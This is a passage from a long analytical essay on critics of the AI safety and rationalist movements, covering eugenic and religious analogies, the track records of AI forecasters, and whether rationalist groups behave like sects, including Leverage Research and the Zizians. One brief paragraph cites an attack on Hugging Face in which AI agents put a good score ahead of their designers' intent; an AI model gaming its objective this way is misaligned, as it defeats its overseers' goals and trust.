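The term has become common among critics of the AI industry, who use it in several ways. Torres (2025), in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, uses the history to attack people who want machines or altered humans to replace humanity. The essay opens with an interview in which Thiel hesitated when asked whether he would prefer the human race to endure. He eventually said yes, then added that he wanted technology to change people's hearts, minds and whole bodies. Torres contrasts this with the eugenicists of the last century, who favoured certain groups within the human species. "Eugenics" here covers replacing humanity as well as improving it, a much broader meaning than Galton's.

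Wallens (2026) argues in *Red Lines* that technology leaders use warnings of a rogue AI to conceal reactionary aims. Some executives may well benefit from sounding alarmed. But the argument fits people like Jacob Coxon less well, since he left a well-paid job and asked for a slowdown.

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) adopts Gebru and Torres's account of the eugenic lineage and asks whether AI safety research ignores harm to Black people. Silva used a language model to sort 69,290 papers accepted by ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total to 6.4%. Of 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none made it central. Harms that affect society directly were mentioned in 11% of safety papers, compared with 78% of ethics papers.

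This result comes partly from the sorting, because each paper could go into only one class and Silva's definition of ethics includes research on discrimination. A study of racist chatbots would therefore usually count as ethics and not as safety. Specialization would also produce a gap, since people who study extinction seldom write about hiring. Silva's point about the safety frameworks that leading AI companies publish is stronger. Most of them set thresholds for dangerous weapons, hacking and loss of control, but none for discrimination, with Nvidia and Cohere as exceptions. In setting these thresholds, companies choose whose injuries can delay a product. That choice could come from ideas inherited from eugenics or from the belief that extinction is worse than everything else, and we can't tell which from Silva's figures.

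Other scholars describe the industry's beliefs without tracing them to Galton. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) examines the belief that technology is the best way to solve any social problem, and treats longtermism as a view that can either support this doctrine or lead people to criticize it. This distinction fits Yudkowsky better than grouping the beliefs into a single bundle does. *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations* traces Big Tech's thinking through "up wing" futurism, which looks to technology as a way out of the conflict between left and right. The name recalls the UpWingers, a group that the futurist F. M. Esfandiary formed in New York in the 1960s. Bostrom's history includes him as an early transhumanist.

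### Bernal, Teilhard, Tipler and Fedorov

Some of the futurists' hopes appeared earlier in the work of a communist physicist, a Jesuit, a cosmologist and a Russian librarian. Transhumanists acknowledge some of these men far more than others.

The communist J. D. Bernal published *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* in 1929. He deliberately borrowed his framework from Christianity, taking the title from the three traditional enemies of the Christian soul, which he proposed to defeat by science. People would escape the world by living in space colonies and escape the flesh by replacing their bodies part by part, until only the brain was left in a protective case. Psychology would deal with the devil, meaning our own irrationality. Of the four men, Bernal has the best-documented influence. In his history, Bostrom names Bernal as a forerunner and says that Robert Ettinger, who launched cryonics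 in the 1960s, continued the tradition of Haldane and Bernal. The novelist Arthur C. Clarke admired the book, so its ideas could also have reached the Extropians through science fiction.

Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit priest who studied fossils, thought that evolution was joining human minds into a layer of thought around the earth, the noosphere, which would finally converge on God at what he called the Omega Point. Huxley, who popularized the word "transhumanism", was his friend and helped bring this Catholic vision of evolution to English readers by writing the introduction to the 1959 English edition of Teilhard's best-known book. This is a real connection between theology and transhumanism, but like the eugenic one, it is hard to trace after Huxley.

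In the 1990s, the physicist Frank Tipler made the Omega Point a theory of cosmology. He supposed that the universe would one day collapse and that an advanced civilization could draw energy from the collapse to compute faster and faster. It could then do infinitely many calculations in a finite time, much as infinitely many doublings fit into ten years in the toy equation for an intelligence explosion. With unlimited computing, the civilization could resurrect the dead by simulating everyone who had ever lived.

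Bostrom calls this an "eschatological version" of the singularity and traces it from Teilhard through Tipler. He says their ideas "have not caught on" among transhumanists or scientists, and that the evidence now points to a universe that will expand forever. He had a motive to distance himself from these ideas, because he wanted transhumanism to be academically respectable. Moravec and Kurzweil also hoped to bring back the dead by simulating them, so this part of Tipler's vision was less foreign to the movement than Bostrom implies.

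Nikolai Fedorov, who died in 1903, was a devout Orthodox Christian and a librarian in Moscow. He taught that humanity's common task was to use science to resurrect all its dead ancestors, which he believed children owed to their parents. The living would have to control nature, gather the scattered matter of the dead and settle other planets to make room for everyone. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, the pioneer of rocket theory, read in Fedorov's library as a teenager, though historians disagree about how much Fedorov influenced him.

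*TESCREAL*, a later reference entry by Torres, traces the movement to nineteenth-century Russian Cosmism as well as eugenics. In the earlier conversation with Gebru, Torres mentioned the Russians but said that the two of them were concentrating on Goertzel's modern version. Goertzel adopted the Russians' name for his philosophy about a century after Fedorov, which shows that he knew of them but not that he got his ideas from them. Bostrom's history goes back as far as the Epic of Gilgamesh but doesn't mention Fedorov.

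Fedorov's plan is nevertheless closer to Kurzweil's hope of recreating his father than anything in Galton's work. Nobody has shown that Kurzweil got the idea from Fedorov, and a son who misses his father could easily think of it himself.

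## Whether likeness to religion counts against the forecasts

Suppose Geraci is right that hopes and fears about AI follow an old religious pattern. Critics give two arguments that the forecasts are therefore wrong. Some argue from the belief's origins, which is a logical mistake. Others argue from what happened to earlier beliefs of the same kind, which is a serious argument but proves less than it seems to.

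### The argument from origins

Someone who rejects a belief because of how people came to hold it commits what philosophers call the genetic fallacy. In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a Belgian priest and physicist, proposed that the universe began as a single dense "atom". The astronomer Fred Hoyle suspected that his colleagues liked the idea because it reminded them of Genesis, and he may have been right about some of them. But in the 1960s radio astronomers detected the faint glow that such a beginning should have left behind.

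The origin of a forecast matters when we have no other evidence for it. If a friend tells you that a share price will rise, and you learn that he dreamt it, you lose your reason to believe him, but you have no new reason to think the price will fall. Likewise, if a critic proved that Yudkowsky took his forecast from the Book of Daniel, Yudkowsky's confidence would no longer be evidence for it. Other people could still examine AI systems and the arguments for themselves.

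Josh Marshall, the founder of Talking Points Memo, avoids the fallacy in the column where he calls the movement's ideas absurd. He admits that he isn't qualified to judge the technology, and he doesn't conclude that "AI is fine." But it gives him "a lot of pause" that so many of the people who predict doom belong to the same few communities. This worry is reasonable, because agreement is weaker evidence when people got their belief from one another than when they reached it independently.

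### The argument from past failures

Geraci argued by induction in a 2018 essay on Moravec and Kurzweil for CenSAMM, a research centre on apocalyptic movements. He pointed out that "no apocalyptic vision of the future has yet come true" and asked why anyone should believe the latest ones. He thought the future Moravec predicted looked hardly closer than it had in the 1980s. He also noted that Kurzweil's team at Google was working on software that suggests quick replies to emails, and he thought the leap from there to godlike machines was much greater than its advocates admitted.

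That part of the essay is out of date. Today's leading systems also grew out of programs that predict text, and Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that in November 2026 one of Anthropic's mathematicians announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with the company's model Claude. But a machine can be brilliant at mathematics without being godlike, so Geraci's general argument still holds. Its strength depends on which earlier predictions we compare with the new ones.

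William Miller used scripture to date the end of the world. Every prediction dated that way has failed, which shows that the method is bad. Those failures are much weaker evidence against people who use other methods, just as an epidemiologist's warning doesn't become less credible because astrologers have also predicted plagues.

The AI forecasters most closely resemble people who extended a technological trend far beyond the data, and the record of those people is also poor. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, describe how the American historian Henry Adams noticed how fast coal output was doubling and concluded that human thought accelerated in the same way. In 1909 he predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Vernor Vinge wrote in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence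 within thirty years, which meant by 2023, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards.

Scientists who warned of specific dangers have sometimes done better. In 1974 two chemists argued that gases from spray cans and refrigerators could destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. In 1987 governments agreed to restrict the gases, and the layer has begun to recover. Someone who counted only disasters would wrongly call that warning a failed prophecy. Yudkowsky's forecast is also conditional, since he describes what will happen if the companies carry on. But the chemists could test the reaction in a laboratory, and he can't run experiments on a superintelligence because none exists.

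### Predictions that nobody would live to count

Nobody can look back on a correct prediction of human extinction. If a thousand planets each faced ten separate dangers, and each danger had a 50% chance of killing everyone, the chance of a planet surviving all ten would be 1 in 1,024, so about one planet would survive. Its historians would write that every prediction of extinction had failed. Historians on a planet that never faced any danger would write the same thing, so we can't tell from the failed predictions alone which kind of planet we live on.

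Philosophers disagree about how far to take this. In a story by John Leslie, fifty marksmen fire at a prisoner and all of them miss. The prisoner couldn't have observed his own death, but he would be foolish to dismiss his survival on that ground, because it is far more likely if the marksmen meant to miss. By the same reasoning, humanity's long survival is some evidence that the dangers so far were small.

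The effect is also limited to forecasts of events that would leave no survivors. If Christ had returned in 1844, people would have recorded it, and if Kurzweil's Singularity arrives on time, billions of people will witness it. Since no one would be left to record a correct forecast of extinction, the historical record is a less reliable guide to extinction, but that is no reason to expect it.

### How much evidence it would take

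Laplace worked out that after *n* failures and no successes, and with no other information, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is 1/(*n* + 2). Someone who counts 198 failed forecasts of apocalypse would therefore give the next one a 1 in 200 chance of being right, while someone who thinks only eight earlier forecasts are comparable would start at 1 in 10.

New evidence is easiest to add if we write the starting figure as odds. A probability of one in 200 is odds of 1 to 199. By Bayes' rule, we multiply the odds by how many times more likely the evidence is if the forecast is true than if it is false. Suppose machines start to do much of the research on their own successors, and this is ten times as likely if the forecast is true as if it is false. The odds become 10 to 199, a probability of about 5%. Another discovery of the same strength raises the odds to 100 to 199, or about 33%,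 and a third raises them to 1,000 to 199, or about 83%.

A long history of failure therefore puts a forecast at a disadvantage, but three good pieces of evidence can overcome it if each adds new information. If the second discovery is only another test of the same skill, then given the first, it might be just 1.2 times as likely if the forecast is true as if it is false. The probability would then rise only from 4.8% to 5.7%. Two people can therefore accept the same prior and the same news and still disagree about the forecast, because they disagree about whether the news counts as one discovery or three.

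### Whether the experts borrowed their confidence

Fisher and Severini, who work in a department of government, think most of the dispute about AI's future depends on whether a machine can be intelligent at all, how far ahead anyone can forecast technology, and whether progress speeds up, holds steady or slows down, rather than on AI itself. They argue that people who call a transformation by AI inevitable, from Vinge and Kurzweil to Sam Altman, still rely on the assumptions of the Singularity movement and show "a sort of faith in technology".

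Bostrom's *Superintelligence* rejects Kurzweil's curves and relies on surveys of experts instead, but Fisher and Severini argue that the surveys reintroduce the same assumptions. In one survey, only 31% of those invited replied, and about 68% of the respondents came from conferences that the pollsters had run themselves. Those conferences were unlikely to attract people who don't take the subject of human-level AI seriously.

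This is a good objection to those surveys, but researchers outside such conferences have since underestimated the pace of AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median forecast for when AI would solve a mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of those problems, on the equations of fluid flow.

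Sceptics rely on general patterns too. Theodore Modis, a persistent critic of Kurzweil, thinks that growth under competition follows an S-shaped curve. In 2005 he fitted one to internet use and expected it to level off at around 72%, but in the United States it has reached about 92%. The economist Daron Acemoglu makes a narrower argument that has held up better so far. He wrote in 2024 that where nobody can say clearly what a good result is, machines have to learn by copying people and so won't surpass them. Machines' successes in mathematics don't refute him, because proofs, unlike decisions in management or design, can be checked as right or wrong.

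Fisher and Severini's argument is strongest against the claim that the process is inevitable, and Yudkowsky would agree with them on that point, since he wants governments to halt it. Fisher and Severini add that believing the process is inevitable can help make it so, because companies that expect a rival to build the machine will race to build it first.

### Kurzweil's scorecard

Kurzweil has put dates on his predictions, which many prophets avoid doing. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes the years 2009 and 2019 in detail. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, he later reviewed all 147 of his predictions for 2009 and judged 127 correct.

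For *Assessing Kurzweil*, Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom's colleague at Oxford, divided the text into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to judge them. Of their verdicts, 42% were "true" or "weakly true", 46% were "false" or "weakly false", and the rest were undecided. A second group was harsher, with 30% true and 57% false.

Such scores depend on how the text is divided into predictions. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long journeys, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong counted this as two predictions. One assessor marked the first false and the second true, so Kurzweil scored one out of two although the change he forecast hadn't happened. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* also found his prophecies hard to score.

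Kurzweil did worse over twenty years. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports a second exercise in which volunteers rated 12% of his statements true, 12% weakly true, 15% weakly false and 52% false. He was most wrong about virtual reality, expecting phone calls with three-dimensional images so convincing that people could mistake them for a real visitor. Two of the failed predictions, that most teaching and most meetings would take place remotely, came true a year late because of a pandemic.

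Kurzweil's forecasts about software were better than those about hardware and biology. In 1999 few people would have believed that neural networks would be in wide use twenty years later, or that ordinary people would hold conversations through translation apps. For predictions this detailed, 42% correct after ten years and 24% after twenty is a respectable record. But it gives little support to his 2045 date, which he set forty years in advance. He has not revised that date or 2029, and he maintained that the predictions he counted as wrong "were not all wrong".

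### Yudkowsky's early dates

Yudkowsky's early forecasts failed more completely. Garfinkel (2022), in *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, calls his record "at best fairly mixed" and warns readers not to rely on his near-certainty that misaligned AI would kill everyone. Garfinkel's examples include the claim that Yudkowsky's team could build human-level AI before 2010, and Yudkowsky's prediction, made at about twenty, that nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010" and lead by default to human extinction. Nobody built the nanotechnology, so that forecast failed even allowing for the fact that only a surviving humanity could check it.

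Yudkowsky's defenders say it is unfair to hold his teenage writings against him. His website tells readers to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. He also insisted at the time that 2005 was a target rather than a projection, and he thought he could meet it with funding of a hundred million dollars a year.

They are right that a disowned argument is no longer part of his case. But anyone deciding how far to trust his judgement can reasonably consider his whole record, and the nanotechnology forecast has the same outline as his current one. In both, a technology arrives suddenly and kills everyone unless a few people act in time. Garfinkel is modest about his essay's reliability and gives himself about a 50% chance of wanting to correct something in it.

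Unlike Kurzweil, Yudkowsky revised his beliefs drastically and mostly stopped giving dates. This makes his forecasts harder to prove wrong, but it also leaves him with fewer successes. According to Longterm Wiki, he bet in 2021 that the chance of AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025 was above 16%. AI reached the gold standard in 2025. His forecast was more accurate than lower ones, though a 16% chance still means the event probably won't happen.

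### The forecasts of 2025 and 2026

The critics of AI forecasters had their best moment early in 2026. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus approvingly quotes the writer Casey Mock's verdict that the doomers' predictions had been wrong "nearly without exception". Mock had a point about politics, because few doomers foresaw how eagerly a defense secretary would want the technology they called dangerous. But his verdict on their predictions about what AI can do looks much worse at the end of the year.

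Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in October 2026 and found that almost everyone had expected too little. Superforecasters, people with the best records on geopolitical questions, missed by the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd thinks a listener who stretched their "six months" to between six and 18 would have done well. These are some of the results he reports:

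| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Todd: 32% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd: 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Superforecasters: OpenAI and Anthropic together earning at a rate of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| *AI 2027* scenario: the largest AI company earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026 | About $65 billion |

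Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist careers charity, so he isn't a neutral judge, but he is critical of his own forecasting. He had given AI a 7% chance of solving a famous open problem in mathematics by the end of 2027. "Almost everyone" may be too strong for the earlier part of the period. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecaster expected a score of 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7%. The largest error was a 20-point underestimate on a hacking test.

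The AI Futures Project, a small group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo had earned his reputation with a 2021 essay predicting the next five years. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* praises that essay as nearly all correct, with exceptions such as a wave of AI propaganda that never came. Scott Alexander wrote that praise while helping with *AI 2027*, but anyone can check the 2021 essay, which was published more than a year before ChatGPT.

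The group has since changed its dates several times:

- In April 2025 it named 2027 as the most likely year for AI to automate coding and go on to superintelligence.
- At the end of December 2025 it moved superintelligence to 2034, and Kokotajlo said that things were going "somewhat slower" than in the scenario (The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds', expert warns*).
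- In August 2026 its dates moved slightly earlier, as Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, explain.
- In November 2026 Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, wrote that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows things down. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

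A report by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, prompted the November change. METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice its historical pace, mostly because of help from AI. Lifland and colleagues admit that such a speed-up had a chance of under 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model, which was less than three months old. They are not sure why the model was wrong, and they got some of their new dates from the same model by discarding every run that didn't match METR's estimate.

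Forecasters who change their minds when the evidence changes are doing what the Sequences recommend. But a date that moves from 2027 to 2034 and back within 19 months is too unstable to plan a life around. The evidence behind the latest move is also mostly secret. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic redacted the most important data, and that OpenAI, which published more detailed figures on a similar measure, found only a small increase in its own pace. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that figures on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally show it performing much worse on real work than the benchmarks suggest. He says the gap widened between June and October.

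### Faster machines and the end of the story

Even a perfect record of forecasting benchmarks would leave open the main question, which is whether superintelligence would be good or fatal. Suppose someone thinks there is a 90% chance that AI will stall well short of superintelligence, a 5% chance of a good superintelligence, and a 5% chance of a fatal one. She then sees progress that is ten times likelier if either kind of superintelligence is coming than if AI will stall. Her estimate for each kind should rise to about 26%, so the progress gives her no reason to expect one kind over the other.

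| Future | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AI stalls | 90% | 47% |
| Superintelligence, and people flourish | 5% | 26% |
| Superintelligence, and everyone dies | 5% | 26% |

She should now be much more worried and much more hopeful than before. The good ending and the fatal one are still as likely as each other, because the evidence was equally likely under both. Kurzweil and Yudkowsky can therefore both cite the same mathematical breakthroughs as support, but the breakthroughs don't favor either forecast over the other.

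She would need evidence about what powerful systems do when they can act freely to judge which of the two endings is more likely. The attack on Hugging Face is such evidence, because the agents put a good score ahead of what their designers wanted. Yudkowsky can take it as a small example of the failure he predicts. An optimist can answer that it happened while people could still notice and respond. Both points are valid but limited, so the attack should raise her estimate of the fatal ending's likelihood by less than either the headlines or the reassurances suggest.

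Forecasts about AI's effects on society have also done worse than forecasts about its abilities. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania accepts that those who predicted fast improvement were right, but asks where the economic growth and job losses are. Todd agrees that neither has appeared on a large scale, though he and most other forecasters had expected this. The best-known failed forecast is Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 statement that radiologists would be finished within five years.

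Hinton has since explained his mistake in an interview quoted in Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026). Computers did learn to read scans, but cheaper scans led hospitals to order more of them. He had also based his idea of a radiologist on one former student, who "didn't particularly like people" and only read images. Townhall, a conservative site, concludes that lawmakers should leave AI alone, but the case doesn't support so broad a conclusion. Radiologists kept their jobs because hospitals decided how to use the software, while Yudkowsky fears a machine that makes such decisions itself.

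### Whether anyone else agrees

Marshall's worry about witnesses would matter less if people came to the same fear independently. Hinton never belonged to the rationalists, so his alarm is better evidence than another post on Less Wrong, though his forecast about radiologists shows that he can be badly wrong about consequences. According to Fisher and Severini, he has also said that optimism or pessimism about AI is largely a matter of temperament, and that he is "mildly depressed".

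The people who now expect disaster soonest are more closely connected. Mother Jones quotes Paul Christiano, who is now on OpenAI's board, and Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, among the most alarmed voices, and notes that they are married. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it has acknowledged that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to people who work there. One co-author of METR's report received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. Because of these connections, METR's report, the AI Futures Project's new dates and Cotra's alarm are closer to one piece of evidence than to three, though this doesn't show that the estimate is wrong.

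Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, shows that a researcher can know the technology well and reject the conclusion. He concedes that people inside the leading companies have been "right again and again" about what AI would do, and that they forecast it better than he did, but he denies that this makes them right about what comes next. He expects human bottlenecks and the machines' weak intuition and creativity to greatly reduce the effect of self-improvement. He thinks complete extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing, but that AI-assisted attacks on infrastructure are well worth discussing. He also describes the companies' staff as working with "a religious energy", an objection to their judgement that has force only because he gives separate reasons to think they are mistaken.

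### What would change their minds

Some defenders of the forecasts come close to ruling out any evidence against them. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) sort sceptics' arguments by "the type of mistaken thinking involved", and include the point that no catastrophe of this size has happened yet. They consider the past a shaky guide to AI when sceptics appeal to it, but rely on it when they describe AI's progress as exponential. Yudkowsky's point about the witch trials, that an observation and its opposite can't both be evidence for the same conclusion, applies to them too.

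Others have said enough for readers to hold them to it, although few have spelled out a test in so many words.

| Who | What they expect | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Fully automated AI research, probably in 2027 | The end of 2027 without it |
| Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* | A chance of somewhat under 50% for the same thing in 2027 | Nothing close to it by the end of 2028, which would surprise him |
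| Kurzweil | AI that matches people at everything by 2029 | 2030 without it |
| Naam | Real work improving far more slowly than the forecasts | Company data that catches up with them |
| Hanania | AI that behaves like a normal technology | Explosive growth or mass unemployment |
| Yudkowsky | Any superintelligence built with present methods kills everyone | One that runs freely for years without doing so |

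Lifland's group and Mowshowitz both make an exception for a deliberate slowdown. That is fair, since both want a slowdown, but they will need to say in advance how large it must be to excuse a failed forecast. Naam and Hanania face a similar temptation to change the threshold later, because nobody has agreed on how much growth counts as explosive.

Yudkowsky's forecast is the hardest to test. If nobody builds a superintelligence, the forecast will remain untested. A friendly superintelligence would refute it, but he thinks trying to build one would be fatal. In the meantime, his critics can look for failures in less capable systems, such as methods that keep one generation of models obedient but stop working on the next.

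Christiano has offered the nearest date. In November 2026 he said there was "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or somebody would overthrow the government. He gave no probability in that remark, so if neither happens by May 2027, it will count against him only a little.

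## Whether the groups behave like a sect

Torres calls effective altruism a dangerous cult, and other critics use the same word for the rationalists. The charge is about how people in these groups treat one another, so the accuracy of their forecasts can't settle it. Sociologists of religion mostly avoid the word "cult", which is an insult in ordinary speech, and prefer terms they can define.

In the early twentieth century, Max Weber contrasted churches with sects. Most people are born into a church, while a sect admits only those who choose to join and show themselves worthy. Later sociologists, including Rodney Stark and William Bainbridge, asked how far a group's beliefs and habits put it at odds with the society around it. A sect in either sense can be harmless, and the Quakers began as one.

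Critics of the rationalists usually have in mind a *high-demand group*, which claims most of a member's time, money and loyalty. Such groups tend to show four marks:

- charismatic authority, Weber's term for power that rests on followers' belief in a leader's extraordinary gifts
- isolation from people outside the group
- control of members' daily lives, including their work, sleep, money and sex
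- punishment for leaving, such as threats or shunning

Sharing one trait with cults doesn't make a group dangerous. Monasteries control their members' days, and armies punish desertion. Spencer Greenberg, who hosts the podcast Clearer Thinking, thinks people associate perhaps five to ten traits with cults and start to call a group "cult-y" when it has three or four. He agrees that the rationality community has at least one of them, strong beliefs that most of society doesn't share.

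### Readers and residents

Yudkowsky has some charismatic authority. The New York Times' *The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno-Religion* (2025) describes people gathering at Lighthaven every Tuesday evening to discuss Yudkowsky's Sequences, "almost like a Bible study". Sonia Joseph, an AI researcher who spent a summer there, remembered a locked door marked as Yudkowsky's office and told the paper that the place felt "mythic".

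Yudkowsky's readers don't do as he says, or even share his beliefs. Most respondents to the 2024 Less Wrong survey were far less certain of disaster than he is. In *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, an August 2025 inquiry for the magazine Asterisk, Brennan adds that Yudkowsky has kept his distance from the community's houses and meeting places, and surrounds himself with people who disagree with him.

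The wide readership shows almost none of the other marks of a sect. Most readers of Scott Alexander's blog have never been to a meetup. Most Less Wrong survey respondents give little to charity, which suggests that the group does not control its members' money. People can leave just by no longer reading. Some of the post-rationalists left and now make fun of the community online, where their old friends still argue with them.

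Leaving is harder for someone in Berkeley who lives in a group house, works for a rationalist nonprofit and is dating a colleague. Even if nobody punishes her for leaving, she might lose her home, job and partner at once. Joseph told The New York Times that programmes like the one she attended at Lighthaven matter more than universities for getting into AI safety.

Open dissent counts strongly against the charge. Less Wrong published Karnofsky's attack on Yudkowsky's institute, and Hanson argued against Yudkowsky on the blog they shared. The ban on discussing Roko's basilisk is the best-known exception. Zack M. Davis has published very long criticisms of Yudkowsky on Less Wrong, but he also defends the community against outsiders. In *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Lighthaven*, Davis (as ZMD) tells Metz that the New York Times article Metz wrote pushed a "rationalism as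 religion" angle too hard.

### Greg Epstein and the winter solstice

Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard who watched both movements grow there, told The New York Times that rationalism would not have to be much more "cult-y" to be a cult. He pointed to the billions of dollars at stake and the number of lives the group's "eccentric vision" might transform. He also said cultish and fundamentalist religions get people to ignore present problems and focus on a fantastical future.

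Neither point is about how the group treats its members. Money and influence are reasons to watch a movement closely, but they don't make it a sect, since a central bank has more of both. Epstein's second point fits people who can think about nothing except AI, some of whom Brennan met. It fits the allied effective altruists less well, since they still give very large sums to prevent malaria.

The New York Times also described the Secular Solstice, which hundreds of people attend each December in the Bay Area. Ray Arnold, who organized the first one, now works at Lighthaven. The most recent celebration opened with a song about technology, from the Stone Age to the settlement of space. Brennan, the master of ceremonies, warned the audience about nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. Brennan told them that if humanity fails, all the children will die, "and so will everyone else".

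Mosaic's *Silicon Valley’s Pseudo-Religious Awakening* (2023) quotes the religion writer Tara Isabella Burton, who attended a New York solstice in 2018 and described it as a Hanukkah without a god, with battery-operated candles. Ilia Delio, a Franciscan sister and theologian, told The New York Times that religion consists of text, story and ritual, and that the rationalists have all three. By that definition they do resemble a religion. But the definition doesn't cover coercion, and someone who sings about spaceships at a yearly solstice is free never to return.

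### Yudkowsky's warnings about cults

Yudkowsky wrote a series of essays on cults in December 2007. One of them, *Every Cause Wants to Be a Cult*, starts from a news story about Wikipedia administrators who had allegedly become obsessed with banning critics. Yudkowsky argued that a group can become a cult without anyone planning it, because people naturally favour their own side and admire whoever praises the cause most warmly, while doubters fall silent or leave. In his view, a noble purpose doesn't protect a group from this, even if that purpose is to be rational. He compared resisting the tendency to cooling a house in summer, which works only while the air conditioner is running.

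In *Cultish Countercultishness* he warned against the opposite mistake, which is being so afraid of joining a cult that you can't agree with anyone in public. He thought people with this fear should look at the particular things a group does instead of asking whether it is a cult. He allowed no exceptions to a rule in another essay in the series: "Bad argument gets counterargument. Does not get bullet."

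The community's founder saw the danger early and described it well in these essays, but several groups of people who had read the Sequences still became what he had warned about.

### Leverage Research

The philosopher Geoff Anders founded Leverage Research in 2011 to study the mind and, eventually, improve the world on a very large scale. It was close to the rationalists and effective altruists in its early years. The New York Times reports that its group house in Oakland hosted the first international effective altruism summit in 2013.

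According to Brennan's interviewees, Leverage developed a complete theory of psychology called Connection Theory. Members drew charts of their own goals and beliefs and tried to live by them. In an exercise called belief reporting, they resolved to tell the truth and then announced what they "really" believed. Someone who announced in a moment of irritation that she didn't love her partner might end the relationship.

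Some researchers then began to think that mental processes could pass from one person to another through tiny facial expressions. They called these processes demons, at first as a metaphor. Many of them eventually decided that the occult was a real way to influence the subconscious. People had to work around one another's beliefs about magic even to settle whose turn it was to fetch the groceries, and the factions ended up fighting each other with rituals.

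Leverage strongly showed two of the four marks. It was isolated, because members lived, worked, socialized and dated together, and the research groups kept their findings secret even from each other. It also managed much of members' daily lives, including meals, transport, post and a kind of therapy, with sessions that could last six hours. But the people Brennan spoke to did not put the blame on one leader. They said that in the worst research groups everyone was both a victim and a perpetrator, while other groups stayed more or less normal to the end.

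The organization broke up its old structure in 2019 and turned to the history of science. In October 2021 Zoe Curzi, a former member, published an account of severe distress that continued after she left. The organization then held its own inquiry and concluded that a small minority of members had had very bad experiences. It had an interest in reporting a low figure, but its conclusion is compatible with what Brennan heard.

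### Distress around MIRI and CFAR

Curzi's account prompted another that month. Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher who had worked at MIRI, wrote on Less Wrong that she had a psychotic episode in 2017 and was hospitalized. She connected it with the atmosphere around MIRI and CFAR, where people expected disaster soon, kept research secret and worried that a careless idea could help destroy the world.

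Taylor's post drew hundreds of comments on the community's website. Alexander, a psychiatrist, put more of the blame on a separate circle of friends than on either organization, and Taylor disagreed. MIRI had said publicly in 2018 that it kept results secret so that they would not help others build dangerous AI. That reason is sensible if the danger is real, but it doesn't make secrets easier to live with. Psychosis also tends to begin in early adulthood, when many people join this community. Some members would therefore have fallen ill wherever they worked, and one person's history can't show how much the setting contributed.

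CFAR has admitted some faults. It published an account of its mistakes in dealing with the leader of Black Lotus, a Burning Man camp. Former associates accuse the leader of sexual abuse. SFist's *NYT Gives Some Slightly Better PR to Berkeley Rationalist Group* (2025) reports that Anna Salamon, who runs CFAR, has acknowledged that its gatherings were unintentionally an ideal breeding ground for the Zizians. But Brennan points out that CFAR tested its techniques mostly on outside volunteers, for about an hour at a time, and dropped the ones that didn't seem to help.

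### The Zizians

Jack LaSota wrote a blog about veganism, decision theory and AI under the name Ziz. Outsiders call the people around her Zizians. There are no more than a dozen of them, according to New Humanist. Most are transgender, and many lived together, first on boats and later in converted trucks. Salamon says LaSota manipulated isolated and vulnerable people, partly by depriving them of food and sleep. ABC News' *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings* (2026) reports that LaSota's lawyers deny that she and her friends have formed a cult and say she rejects the name Zizian.

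The group had broken with the rationalists before any of the killings. In November 2019 LaSota and three others went to a CFAR reunion in masks to protest against the organization, and police arrested them.

Authorities link the group to six deaths.

| Date and place | Who died | Whom prosecutors have charged |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, Vallejo, California | Emma Borhanian | Suri Dao and Alexander Leatham |
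| 31 December 2022, Chester Heights, Pennsylvania | Rita and Richard Zajko | Their daughter, Michelle Zajko |
| 17 January 2025, Vallejo | Curtis Lind | Maximilian Snyder |
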